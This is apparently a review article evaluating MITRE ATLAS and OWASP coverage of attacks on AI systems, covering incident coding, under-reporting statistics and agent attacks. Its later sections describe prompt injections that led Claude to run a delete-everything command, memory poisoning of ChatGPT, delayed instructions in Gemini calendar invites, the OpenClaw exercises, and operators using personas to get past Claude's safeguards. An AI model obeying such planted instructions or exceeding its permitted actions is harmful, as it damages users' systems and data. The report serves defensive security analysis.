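| Someone attacked an AI system in use | Poachers who got past a park's security system and killed four rhinos; Twitter users who hijacked a GPT-3 bot; a prompt injection that made Bing Chat reveal its instructions |
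| No AI system apparent | The theft of $50 million in cryptocurrency from The DAO, an investment fund run by software |

On this reading, only three of the 12 are the kind of incident needed to test ATLAS. The two Autopilot reports, one about a security laboratory's research and one about stickers on a road, also seem to describe the same work, so there may be only 11 separate cases.

The study's labels show that such different events are hard to fit into ATLAS. Foundjem and colleagues label the effect of the Libyan drone attack as Cost Harvesting, an ATLAS technique for running up the cost of a victim's AI service. They give the bank fraud the same label, perhaps because it cost the victim money. They label the DAO theft as Evade AI Model but name no model that the thief could have evaded.

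These labels may come from applying ATLAS to events it was never meant to cover, so they are weak evidence of a gap in ATLAS. They are still a reason not to count all 12 cases as successful matches.

### Coding one case: Tek Fog

For each case, Foundjem and colleagues recorded the attacker's goal, how much the attacker knew about the target model, whether the attack was aimed at particular victims, and which tactics the attacker used, and in what order. They also tried to identify the model involved.

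Their worked example is Tek Fog, which entered the database through a 2022 article on Indian politics. According to their summary, its operators used it to create temporary email addresses, manipulate trending topics on social media, take over inactive WhatsApp accounts and build a database of citizens to harass. They coded it in four steps. The last column of the table gives the most likely basis for each label.

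| Step | Tactic | Technique | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resource Development | Establish Accounts | The temporary email addresses |
| 2 | Initial Access | Valid Accounts | The WhatsApp accounts |
| 3 | AI Attack Staging | Create Proxy AI Model: Use Pre-Trained Model | A language model that may have written the messages |
| 4 | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | The collection of personal information |

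Steps 1, 2 and 4 are reasonable labels for ordinary online abuse. Step 3 is the only one that involves AI, and it looks wrong. If Tek Fog had a language model, the attackers used it to write propaganda. They were not attacking another model, so they did not need a proxy to practise on.

The researchers also gave the case no label under Impact, although the main harm in the story is spreading propaganda, the app's supposed purpose. ATLAS had a technique called External Harms, which they used for the hijacked Twitter bot and which would have been a natural choice here.

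Because the public account of Tek Fog lacked detail, Foundjem and colleagues marked the attacker's knowledge of the model as unavailable, as they did for five other cases, and wrote only that the app "may use" a model such as GPT-2. But their later table of targeted models lists Tek Fog under GPT-2 without the "may". A model that the attackers might have used as a tool is therefore counted as a target, which contributes to the finding that transformers, the family of models that includes GPT-2, are the most frequently targeted type.

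A more basic doubt is whether the reports about Tek Fog are accurate. The Wire, the Indian news site that first published them, took them down in October 2022 pending a review. An analyst can label every step of a reported incident even if the report is wrong.

### Which tactics appeared most often?

One table in the study gives the order of the tactics in each case, and another gives the techniques. The two tables appear inconsistent for two of the 12 cases, so some counts below are ranges. The tactic names used here are the current ATLAS ones.

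| Tactic | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| AI Attack Staging | 8 |
| Impact | 6 or 7 |
| Initial Access | 6 |
| Reconnaissance | 4 or 5 |
| AI Model Access | 4 |
| Resource Development | 2 or 3 |
| Exfiltration | 2 |
| Defense Evasion | 1 |
| Execution | 0 or 1 |
| Persistence, Discovery, Collection | 0 |

Privilege Escalation and Credential Access don't appear in either table.

Foundjem and colleagues also coded 14 well-known research papers. All 14 involve AI Attack Staging and none involves Initial Access, whereas half of the database cases involve Initial Access. This makes sense because researchers usually start with a model they can already use, while an outside attacker has to reach one. But four of the six Initial Access cases are prompt injections, so only the other two, Tek Fog and the disinformation network, are labelled as getting in through an account.

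The zeros at the bottom of the table are poor evidence that attackers rarely use those tactics. A newspaper is unlikely to know about Discovery, for example, unless the victim publishes an investigation.

The order of the steps is also doubtful. The four prompt injection cases list injecting the prompt before crafting the adversarial input, but an attacker has to write a prompt before sending it.

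For their whole collection of 93 threats, Foundjem and colleagues report AI Attack Staging 30 times, Impact 21 times and Resource Development 15 times. The 93 combine the 26 ATLAS case studies, the 12 database cases and 55 items from the literature, so the first count does not mean 30 out of 93 attacks. The 55 literature items seem to be distinct attack methods that an AI system based on GPT-4o extracted from 300 papers, not separate attacks.

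Two security professionals double-checked some of the study's other labels, which record where in an AI system a software flaw occurs, and reached very high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The study reports no agreement figure for the tactics, and cases like Tek Fog suggest that it would be lower.

### Which threats did ATLAS lack?

Foundjem and colleagues report 26 attack scenarios that ATLAS did not document, made up of the 12 database cases and the 14 papers. But they give the number as 32 in their conclusion, with 17 new techniques and 13 tactics.

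A new scenario may use only known techniques. The techniques in the study's results, such as Valid Accounts and Craft Adversarial Data, come from ATLAS. The scenarios could therefore give MITRE more case studies, but they aren't evidence that ATLAS needs more techniques.

The abstract lists three threats as missing from ATLAS: stealing models through commercial language-model services, leaks of training data that a model has memorised, and preference-guided attacks. The model-stealing claim conflicts with the study's coding, which labels three of the papers with the ATLAS technique for extracting a model. ATLAS may instead have lacked a case study of someone doing this to a commercial language model.

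Preference-guided attacks are a better candidate for a new entry. The attacker asks a model to compare versions of a malicious prompt, keeps the one the model picks, and repeats this until a version works. The attacker needs only the model's written answers, not its internal scores. According to the study, the attack works better on larger models because they are better at comparing the prompts.

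ATLAS already had techniques for crafting adversarial inputs, so MITRE could treat this as another way to craft them. But MITRE's test for a new ATT&CK entry is whether defenders would need to do something different. They might here, because Foundjem and colleagues recommend training models to refuse such comparisons and watching for long runs of nearly identical prompts. A sub-technique would be a sensible way to record that advice.

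This threat is the study's most convincing example of a gap in ATLAS, but it came from a research paper rather than an incident in the AI Incident Database.

### Testing OWASP with ATLAS cases

ATLAS's own case studies can be used to test a different catalogue. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 of them with OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. They used directed content analysis, which means they started with OWASP's risks as categories and looked for each one in the case studies.

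Judging by the number of case studies, they probably used an ATLAS release from early 2026. They probably used the 2025 edition of the OWASP list, because the next edition didn't come out until August 2026.

They found that the two catalogues matched substantially but unevenly, with three kinds of gap:

- Some OWASP categories have few ATLAS cases. Misinformation is a likely example, because it often involves no attacker.
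- Some vulnerabilities are specific to one modality, meaning a type of data such as text, images or sound. A swapped face that fools a face recognition system, for instance, has no obvious place in a list for language-model applications.
- OWASP doesn't capture what attackers do to prepare. In the Azure case study, the red team began by searching for published information about its target, and no OWASP risk describes that step.

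OWASP's gap in covering attackers' preparation is the easiest to explain and perhaps the least worrying. Its list is for developers, who can do little to stop a stranger from reading technical papers. A security team that wants to notice an attack early has more use for these preparatory steps, so it would need ATLAS as well.

A shortage of ATLAS cases for an OWASP risk is harder to interpret, because attackers may rarely exploit that risk or MITRE's contributors may not have submitted examples. OWASP's own incident records could help separate these explanations. If a risk had many OWASP records but few ATLAS cases, that would suggest a gap in what MITRE collects.

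### Why ATLAS's own cases can't show that it is complete

Ogbanufe and Agrawal could test OWASP's categories on these cases because OWASP didn't write the categories to fit them. The same cases can't show whether ATLAS has a technique for every attack. MITRE assigns a technique to each step when it writes a case study, so the cases fit ATLAS from the start.

If a new case contains a step that no technique describes, MITRE can add one, as it did when it imported techniques from ATT&CK in 2021.

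Building a catalogue from recorded cases is a good method, but the same cases can't then provide an independent test of it. This problem affects the 26 ATLAS cases in the study by Foundjem and colleagues, which make up more than a quarter of its 93 threats.

The circularity matters much less for the question of whether each technique has been used in an observed attack. If MITRE adds a technique because a criminal used it last month, the incident is still good evidence that someone has used it. MITRE's maturity grades rest on evidence of this kind, so they can be informative about use without showing that ATLAS is complete.

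The AI Incident Database isn't entirely independent of ATLAS either, because MITRE cites some of its records. A researcher who wants an independent test has to remove the incidents MITRE has already used.

### What the evidence adds up to so far

The study by Foundjem and colleagues provides almost no evidence on whether every observed attack has a matching technique. All 12 database cases received labels, but only cases that matched ATLAS or ATT&CK could be labelled. Ogbanufe and Agrawal show that the answer is no for OWASP, which has no entries for attackers' preparation.

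The 12 cases offer a little more evidence on whether every technique has an observed attack. The researchers counted 15 techniques in them, or 14 if Evade AI Model, which appears under two tactics, is counted once. The version of ATLAS they used had 91 techniques and sub-techniques, so the cases cover about 15% of them. Attackers have probably used a larger share, since 12 cases can't include every attack, but some of the 14 techniques appear only in research or in doubtful labels.

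Krawczyk and colleagues cite a larger analysis, of 500 attacks from what they call the MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset. It places 53.6% of the vulnerabilities in models, 35.2% in data and 11.2% in deployment, but sorting attacks into these three broad levels doesn't show whether each one fits an ATLAS technique. The 500 also can't all be ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only 57 of those in May 2026.

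### A fairer test

Foundjem and colleagues suggest a follow-up study that would compare their system's predictions with labels from investigations of reported failures and measure how well the people assigning labels agree. To test ATLAS itself, researchers could choose one release and collect attacks on AI systems that became public after it, since MITRE couldn't have based that release's techniques on those attacks. The researchers would keep every attack, including those that seemed to match no ATLAS technique.

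Two analysts would then label each attack independently. Their options would need to include both "no technique fits", which indicates a gap in ATLAS, and "the account is too thin to tell", which indicates a gap in the report. If nobody knows how the poachers got past the park's security system, for example, the analysts can't tell whether ATLAS covers the technique they used.

In an invented example, analysts label 100 attacks. They match 55 to ATLAS techniques, decide that no technique fits 15, and can't tell for the other 30. ATLAS therefore describes between 55% and 85% of the attacks, depending on how many of the unclear ones fit. Leaving out the unclear attacks gives 55 out of 70, or 79%, but using that figure for all 100 assumes that the unclear attacks fit as often as the clear ones. Reporters may well give the worst explanations of attacks that use unfamiliar methods, which are also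 less likely to fit ATLAS.

The analysts could also borrow a practice from Goals, Methods, and Failures, one of the optional classification schemes in the AI Incident Database. Krawczyk and colleagues explain that it suits short or incomplete reports because users can record their confidence in each label and cite the passage that supports it. Had the analysts done this for Tek Fog, readers would have seen that the label for a proxy model was based on a guess.

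## What can incident records not tell us?

Incident records contain only the attacks that someone noticed and reported, a more basic problem that careful labelling can't solve. An attack missing from the records may be rare, or it may be common but hard to notice.

### Four filters between an attack and a record

An attack becomes a useful public record only if the victim notices it, recognises that the AI system was the target, is willing to disclose it, and gives enough detail for someone else to classify it. Some attacks are lost at each step, and certain kinds are lost much more often than others.

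Suppose someone uses prompt injection to make a shop's chatbot insult its customers. The shop soon finds out because the customers post screenshots. Membership inference against a hospital's model leaves much less visible evidence. The attacker's queries look ordinary, the model keeps working, and the person harmed is a patient who can't read the hospital's logs.

The table shows how many of 10,000 attacks of each kind remain after each filter. The numbers are invented. Each percentage is a share of the attacks in the row above.

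| | Visible prompt injection | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The victim notices | 5,000 (50%) | 500 (5%) |
| The victim recognises that the AI system was the target | 4,000 (80%) | 100 (20%) |
| The victim discloses the attack | 1,000 (25%) | 25 (25%) |
| The account has enough detail to classify | 800 (80%) | 20 (80%) |

The two attacks are equally common here, but prompt injection appears in the records 40 times as often. Victims are equally willing to disclose both, so the whole difference comes from how often each attack is noticed and its target recognised.

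Quiet poisoning can also go unnoticed. If a criminal gang poisons a bank's fraud detector so that it ignores only their transactions, the detector will still do well on the bank's tests. The bank will see a few missed frauds, but every fraud detector misses some. An ordinary fault can also look like poisoning. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, quote a practitioner whose model got worse in a way that resembled poisoning because a badly configured filter had let one very common family of malware distort it.

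Prompt injection can also be hard to notice. When the shop's assistant read the supplier's price list, it could have given the employee the correct price for lamps while sending out the phone numbers.

Research on ordinary hacking provides some evidence of this bias. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) ranked 333 ATT&CK techniques partly by how many known attackers of healthcare organisations had used them. No Reconnaissance technique reached either of the top two priority levels. The paper explains that attackers' earliest moves leave the fewest traces and lead to the fewest published reports, and it warns defenders not to conclude that these moves matter less.

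Evidence can also be lost when an attack is discovered late. Five of the campaigns that Rahi and colleagues examined lasted 517 days on average. That figure is a minimum because ATT&CK lists a campaign only after someone has publicly identified it. The logs that the EU's AI Act requires may be kept for only six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. If an attack on an AI system stayed hidden for 517 days and the victim kept logs for only six months, about the first 11 months of evidence would be gone.

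### If no record shows a technique, how rare is it?

By the statistical rule of three, if none of n incidents used a technique, its true share of all incidents is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from asking how common a technique could be and still be absent by luck. If its true share is p, the chance that one randomly chosen incident didn't use it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n incidents did is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

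(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the approximation works well when p is small.

ATLAS had 57 case studies in May 2026. If none of them used a certain technique, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its frequency of 3/57, or 5.3%. If none of the 7,714 records that OWASP collected used it, the limit is 0.04%, which seems close to proof that nobody uses the technique.

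Both figures are valid only if the records are a random sample of attacks, and the records aren't one. MITRE's contributors choose what to submit, and some of the 57 case studies are exercises. OWASP's records include software flaws that attackers may never have used. Attacks that leave few traces are less likely to enter either collection.

The invented numbers in the table show how badly the rule can fail. Suppose one attack in five is membership inference, and the rest are visible attacks that are 40 times as likely to produce a record. Membership inference will make up about 0.6% of the records, so a collection of 57 records has a 70% chance of containing none. If it contains none, applying the rule of three would put membership inference's share of attacks below 5.3%, when the true share is 20%.

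Collecting more records wouldn't correct this. A set of 7,714 would contain about 48 cases of membership inference, so an analyst would estimate its share very precisely, at 0.6%, and still be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

### Estimating how many incidents are on no list

Another method, capture-recapture, estimates how many incidents are missing from all the lists. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks.

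For incidents, two separate lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 10 incidents are on both. The first list therefore contains 10 of the 50 incidents on the second, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there must be 300 in total:

estimated total = 60 × 50 / 10 = 300

The two lists contain 100 different incidents between them, so about 200 are on neither.

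The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Lists of AI incidents probably aren't independent, because their compilers read the same news and copy from each other. If shared sources raised the overlap from 10 to 30, the estimate would fall to 100, and the analyst would think that only 20 incidents were missing. ATLAS and the AI Incident Database would be a poor pair because MITRE cites some of the database's records.

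Lists with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one list concentrated on banks and the other on hospitals, they might share only two incidents, and the estimate would rise to 1,500. Missed matches also raise the estimate. A bank robbed with a cloned voice might appear by name on one list and as "a financial firm" on the other, so the analyst would count one incident as two. If this happened to five of the ten shared incidents, the estimate would double to 600.

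When the overlap between lists is small, chance can also change the estimate a lot. Even if the lists are independent, a common formula gives a 95% range of roughly 150 to 410 for the original example.

The method also can't count attacks that had no chance of being on either list. If hospitals never notice membership inference, comparing two lists of incidents reported by hospitals won't show how often it happens.

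### Looking for attackers directly

Researchers can avoid some of these filters by studying attackers' behaviour in a company's own data. The best-known attempt concerns gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter a model's output. Much academic work on evasion uses gradients to calculate the most effective change.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no evidence of a real incident caused by this kind of attack. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, its detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand.

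The vast majority of these pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and released screenshots of 100 pages that had evaded the detector. The makers of those pages had used simple tricks, which *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) summarises as cropping, masking, logo stretching and the like, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that they had used gradients.

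This is better evidence than a search of news reports, because no victim had to go public. But the researchers looked only at pages the detector could not classify with confidence. A well-calculated attack might cause the detector to classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, and that page would never have reached the experts. A page's appearance may also not reveal how the attacker designed it. Even if the 100 pages had been a random sample, by the rule of three up to 3% of such pages could still involve gradients.

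Near the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". On their poster, they call for research into the forensics of such attacks, meaning ways to tell afterwards how someone made an input.

They also give effort as a reason to think that the attacks really are uncommon. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal who wants quick results might well prefer the third-place team's method, although it would be rated worse in most research papers.

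Some systems also give attackers very little information for calculating an attack. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and it doesn't respond instantly. A spammer whose message disappears may not know that a model was involved.

If attackers use simple tricks because these take little effort, they could switch to gradient-based attacks once the tricks stop working. Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that the lack of gradient-based attacks in 2022 is permanent.

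### What practitioners said they had seen

An anonymous survey is another way around victims' reluctance to disclose attacks. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues published the answers of 139 people who worked with machine learning. When asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows, 24 of them (17.3%) said yes. Their descriptions were less clear:

| What they described | People |
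|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the poisoning cases is much more convincing. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work.

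The share of respondents who had seen an attack on machine learning could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if the two vehicle cases were accidents, to 14%, if all the vague answers and data breaches were such attacks. Most of that range comes from missing detail, even though the respondents had no need to protect their employers' names.

Respondents also confused one attack with another. One described users testing different comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, and called this membership inference. The users wanted to get past the filter, not to find out what was in its training data, so they were preparing for evasion.

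A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), examined whether outsiders had the access needed for attacks rather than whether attacks had happened. In 37.3% of cases, outsiders could send queries and see the outputs, which is the access membership inference needs. Lack of opportunity is therefore a poor explanation for why so few attacks have been recorded.

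An attacker could poison a private training dataset by tampering with the public sources it is collected from. Only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access their training data, which makes poisoning look harder, but 10% of those with inaccessible training data took more than three-quarters of it from public sources.

The 2023 survey also included a question on how likely respondents were to notice an attack, which would have helped to measure the first of the four filters. Grosse and colleagues had to discard the answers because they clustered around 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, as one would expect if people were guessing.

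Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The later one ended in July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it can't show how often companies experience prompt injection.

### Has anything changed since?

More recent work mostly supports the view that attackers favour simple methods, but it contains few new measurements. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that jailbreaks written by hand circulate on online forums much more widely than adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that an algorithm computes to defeat a model's safeguards. It also reports that basic methods could fool many models that interpret images.

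This fits MITRE's grades for adversarial data, in which only changes made by hand are graded Realized. But forums have their own bias towards tricks that are easy to copy and fun to show off. A criminal who profits from a computed attack has good reason to keep it private.

Pustozerova and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research on AI security had produced relatively few documented operational incidents, and that attackers overwhelmingly preferred cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. For the claim about attackers' preferences, they cite a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Grosse and colleagues. Grosse also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Their claim is therefore not a third independent finding, or evidence of what attackers did in 2026.

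Repeating the 2022 survey with people who run language-model applications would be more informative, especially if it asked them to describe each attack briefly and explain how the victim discovered it.

### Schemes to improve the record

MITRE designed AI Incident Sharing mainly to make victims more willing to disclose attacks. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led ATLAS and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense respectively, explain that an organisation reports an incident in a fixed format under a data-sharing agreement. MITRE keeps the report in a protected database and can remove identifying details before sharing it with a trusted community. The fixed format should also make incidents easier to classify.

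Because these records are private, outsiders can't check them or use them to test a catalogue. MITRE also invited organisations to submit successful red-team exercises, so anyone publishing a total would need to count these separately from real attacks.

There is little evidence of how many organisations have used the ATLAS incident submission system. In late 2024, Liaghati and Baker were still looking for people to test it, and the dashboard for showing trends was only a concept. They mention that more than 150 organisations were involved with ATLAS, but don't give the number of incidents submitted.

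Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts, whose feedback included warnings that incident reports could leak data and that criminals could attack the reporting systems. A database that listed successful attacks and named the victims would be an attractive target.

This reluctance is weaker for vulnerabilities because a company can report a flaw before it harms anyone. The standard scheme is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw in a product a public number. In 2024, MITRE was working with the CVE board to clarify which AI flaws qualify. A related list of general weakness types had gained an entry for software that does not properly check a generative model's output.

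Some flaws in AI products now have CVE numbers, including one in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773). A CVE number isn't evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw. For software in general, the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are confirmed to have exploited, and Rahi and colleagues counted 1,590 entries in it. A similar catalogue for AI flaws would be useful for checking MITRE's Realized grades.

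The AI Vulnerability Database shows how hard it can be to keep contributions coming. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, its website lists 13 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 27 from 2023, but none from later years. It has five reports from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. One of the 2025 reports describes a model's behaviour rather than an attack on it. The model rated a neutral sentence about where a film was made differently depending on the country, which someone had pointed out on Twitter in March 2022.

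The AI Incident Database has far more entries, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most contain only basic information, such as a title, a date and the parties involved. Contributors don't consistently fill in the optional fields for attackers' intentions and the type of failure.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues give its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The reports go to regulators, so they won't automatically become public. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that no standard yet exists for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents.

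A legal duty can't make a company report an attack it hasn't noticed. In the invented example, if every victim who recognised an attack had to disclose it, each count would quadruple, to 3,200 prompt injections and 80 cases of membership inference, and prompt injection would still look 40 times as common as membership inference.

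## Can the catalogues describe attacks on and by AI agents?

An AI agent uses tools, keeps a memory and takes many steps towards a task without asking about each one. An attacker who fools an agent may therefore get it to send an email, pay a bill or delete a file, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

The data file for ATLAS release 2026.07 includes an example from October 2024 (MITRE, 2026). Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF. Anthropic's model Claude was operating a computer, and when a user asked it to work with the file, it ran a command to delete everything on the machine.

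An attack that changes an agent's memory can affect later conversations. Suppose the supplier's price list contained an instruction for the shop's assistant to remember a new bank account for the supplier. An employee who started a new conversation a month later would still get the attacker's account number, even if someone had deleted the price list by then. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware carried out a similar attack on ChatGPT. Instructions hidden in an email changed its memory so that in later conversations it would save sensitive information and look for new instructions in another email from the attacker.

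An attacker can also plant instructions that the model acts on only later. Researchers at SafeBreach put instructions for Google's Gemini in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini read them when the user asked about upcoming events, but acted on them only after a later message, such as "Thanks". A safeguard that blocks risky tools only while the model is reading a stranger's text would not stop this attack.

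### What ATLAS added for agents

The September 2025 release of ATLAS included 14 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity. They fall into five groups by what the attacker is after:

| Target | ATLAS entries |
|---|---|
| What the agent reads or remembers | AI Agent Context Poisoning, with the sub-techniques Memory and Thread |
| The agent's settings | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
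| Passwords and keys | RAG Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| Knowledge of how the agent works | Discover AI Agent Configuration, with the sub-techniques Embedded Knowledge, Tool Definitions and Activation Triggers |
| The company's data | Data from AI Services, with the sub-techniques RAG Databases and AI Agent Tools; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

Three of these entries differ mainly in how far the damage spreads. Poisoning a thread affects one conversation, which may continue over several sessions. Poisoning the memory affects future conversations too. Changing a configuration file affects every agent that uses it, so replacing one misbehaving agent with a new copy wouldn't help.

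In exfiltration through tool use, the attacker gets the agent to put stolen data into an action that looks normal. The shop's assistant might add customers' phone numbers to the notes field of an order it sends to the supplier. A monitor that checks only whether the assistant is allowed to send orders would not flag this order.

MITRE and Zenity adapted these entries from Zenity's AI Agents Attack Matrix, which is based on Zenity's research and other published work. Zenity sells security for agents, so its claims of novelty need checking. For example, its account of a later batch covers AI Agent Clickbait, in which a web page lures an agent into clicking a button or copying code. Zenity presents this as a class of attack missing from traditional cybersecurity models, but MITRE's case study of such an attack describes it as a variation on ClickFix, which tricks people into pasting malicious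 commands into their own computers.

The entries themselves are better supported. Zenity lists five techniques in that batch, and MITRE now grades two of them Realized. One is AI Service API, in which an attacker hides commands to a hacked computer in ordinary traffic to an AI service. The evidence for it is Microsoft's report of malware that used an OpenAI service this way.

### The OpenClaw investigation

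OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. Users can extend it with add-ons called skills. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on it:

| Date | Attacker | What happened | Case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher | He found hundreds of control panels exposed on the internet, read stored credentials and got the assistant to run commands | AML.CS0048 |
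| 26 January | O'Reilly | He published a skill with a hidden instruction that made OpenClaw contact his server | AML.CS0049 |
| 1 February | DepthFirst, a security company | It showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer | AML.CS0050 |
| 3 February | HiddenLayer | It used a web page to plant lasting instructions, so that an attacker could keep sending OpenClaw new commands | AML.CS0051 |

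MITRE's report calls these four cases "critical incidents", and the announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), calls them "OpenClaw incidents". But in the ATLAS data file, MITRE correctly labels all four as exercises, since every attacker was a researcher showing what was possible.

Two of the exercises did affect strangers, though. O'Reilly reached assistants that belonged to real people, and 16 users downloaded and ran his skill in its first eight hours. He used the access only to warn them. The report also mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but links them to flaws that let an attacker make a skill look trustworthy. Most of those downloads were therefore probably fake, and the 16 users are a better measure of the skill's reach.

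The report also describes "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw". This probably means new to ATLAS, because MITRE adds that others had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. MITRE doesn't identify the seven. At least four techniques in the data file have a creation date of 30 January 2026, in the middle of the investigation. Three of them refer to existing ATT&CK techniques, including Escape to Host, which means breaking out of an isolated environment into the computer that runs it. The fourth, AI Agent, covers attackers who use a victim's agent to control the victim's system.

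### Common steps are not always chokepoints

MITRE drew the four attacks as a graph of connected techniques and looked for the most common ones. It identified direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. MITRE proposes using the most frequent techniques to find the most likely weaknesses. Sundar goes further and calls them "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

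Four exercises are very little evidence for either claim. Three people or teams carried them out on one product within ten days, and the graph shows only what they did. Researchers tend to try whatever is new and interesting, whereas a criminal might prefer to steal a password.

A common step also isn't necessarily a chokepoint, a step that an attacker can't avoid. Three of the four attacks sent instructions to the model, but DepthFirst's did not need to. A script on its web page stole a login token from the user's browser and used the token to change OpenClaw's settings, so even perfect protection against prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

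The report is more useful where it explains why the attacks worked. OpenClaw stored text from web pages, users and skills in one memory, with no record of which source to trust and no expiry date. A developer can fix that without knowing how common the attack is. MITRE lists measures for it, including hardening the memory and separating the agent's components. But the mitigations for three techniques were "still under investigation". One of those techniques was changing the agent's configuration, which MITRE had just named as a common step.

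OpenClaw's developers have found ATLAS useful anyway. The project's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that its community maintains, uses the catalogue to organise threats to the OpenClaw assistant, its chat connections and its skills marketplace.

### From observation to entry

MITRE created all four OpenClaw case studies on 6 February, between 3 and 12 days after the attacks. That is extremely fast for ATLAS, as other dates in the data file show:

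| Attack | Date of attack or report | Case study created | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer's PDF attack on Claude | 24 October 2024 | 30 January 2026 | 15 months |
| Malicious code in Amazon's coding assistant | 13 July 2025 | 30 January 2026 | Over 6 months |
| Calendar invitations that manipulated Gemini | 6 August 2025 | 31 July 2026 | Nearly 12 months |
| Four attacks on OpenClaw | 25 January to 3 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 3 to 12 days |
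| Copying of Claude that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies | 23 February 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Theft of secrets through a Claude coding tool, shown by Microsoft | 5 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 8 weeks |

MITRE can evidently catalogue an attack within days when it makes a special effort. Other well-documented new attacks now seem likely to take a month or two. The long delays are partly due to a backlog, since in July 2026 MITRE was still adding cases from 2025.

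These delays start when someone publishes the attack, or shortly before. All four OpenClaw cases came from researchers who wanted to publicise them immediately. A criminal who found the same flaws would have kept quiet, and the delay between first use and catalogue entry could be years. Creation dates are also only a rough guide to publication. For example, Escape to Host has a creation date two days before the OpenClaw attack that its description most resembles.

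### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Attackers target AI agents and also use them as tools against ordinary companies. MITRE records much of the second kind of activity in ATT&CK.

Version 19 of ATT&CK, from April 2026, added a campaign in which people used Anthropic's Claude to automate operations against about 30 organisations. According to the description reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the operators divided their attacks into small tasks and invented personas to get past Claude's safeguards. Claude's agents did most of the work, but MITRE treats the people as the attackers. Version 20 added a campaign that MITRE describes as "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure". The word "assisted" again implies that AI was a tool, and the victim was a government rather than an AI system.

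MITRE seems to assign attacks to ATLAS or ATT&CK mainly by target. An attempt to fool, steal or damage an AI system goes in ATLAS, while an attack that only uses AI to help break into an ordinary network goes in ATT&CK.

The techniques only loosely follow this division. SCYTHE, a security vendor, lists Generate Content and Query Public AI Services among the additions in version 19. MITRE's release notes for version 20 mention both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques, which suggests that ATT&CK now covers some attacks in which AI is more than a tool. ATLAS also has entries for attackers' use of AI, such as the malware that got its commands from a language model.

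ATLAS and ATT&CK can both describe attacks that use fake video. ATLAS has Generate Deepfakes, which is about generative AI. The corresponding ATT&CK text, also reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, covers fake audio, images and video, whether made with AI or with ordinary editing tools. ATT&CK's broader scope is better for a bank that receives a fake video call, because the bank may never learn how the caller made it, while ATLAS's is better for someone studying what generative AI has made easier.

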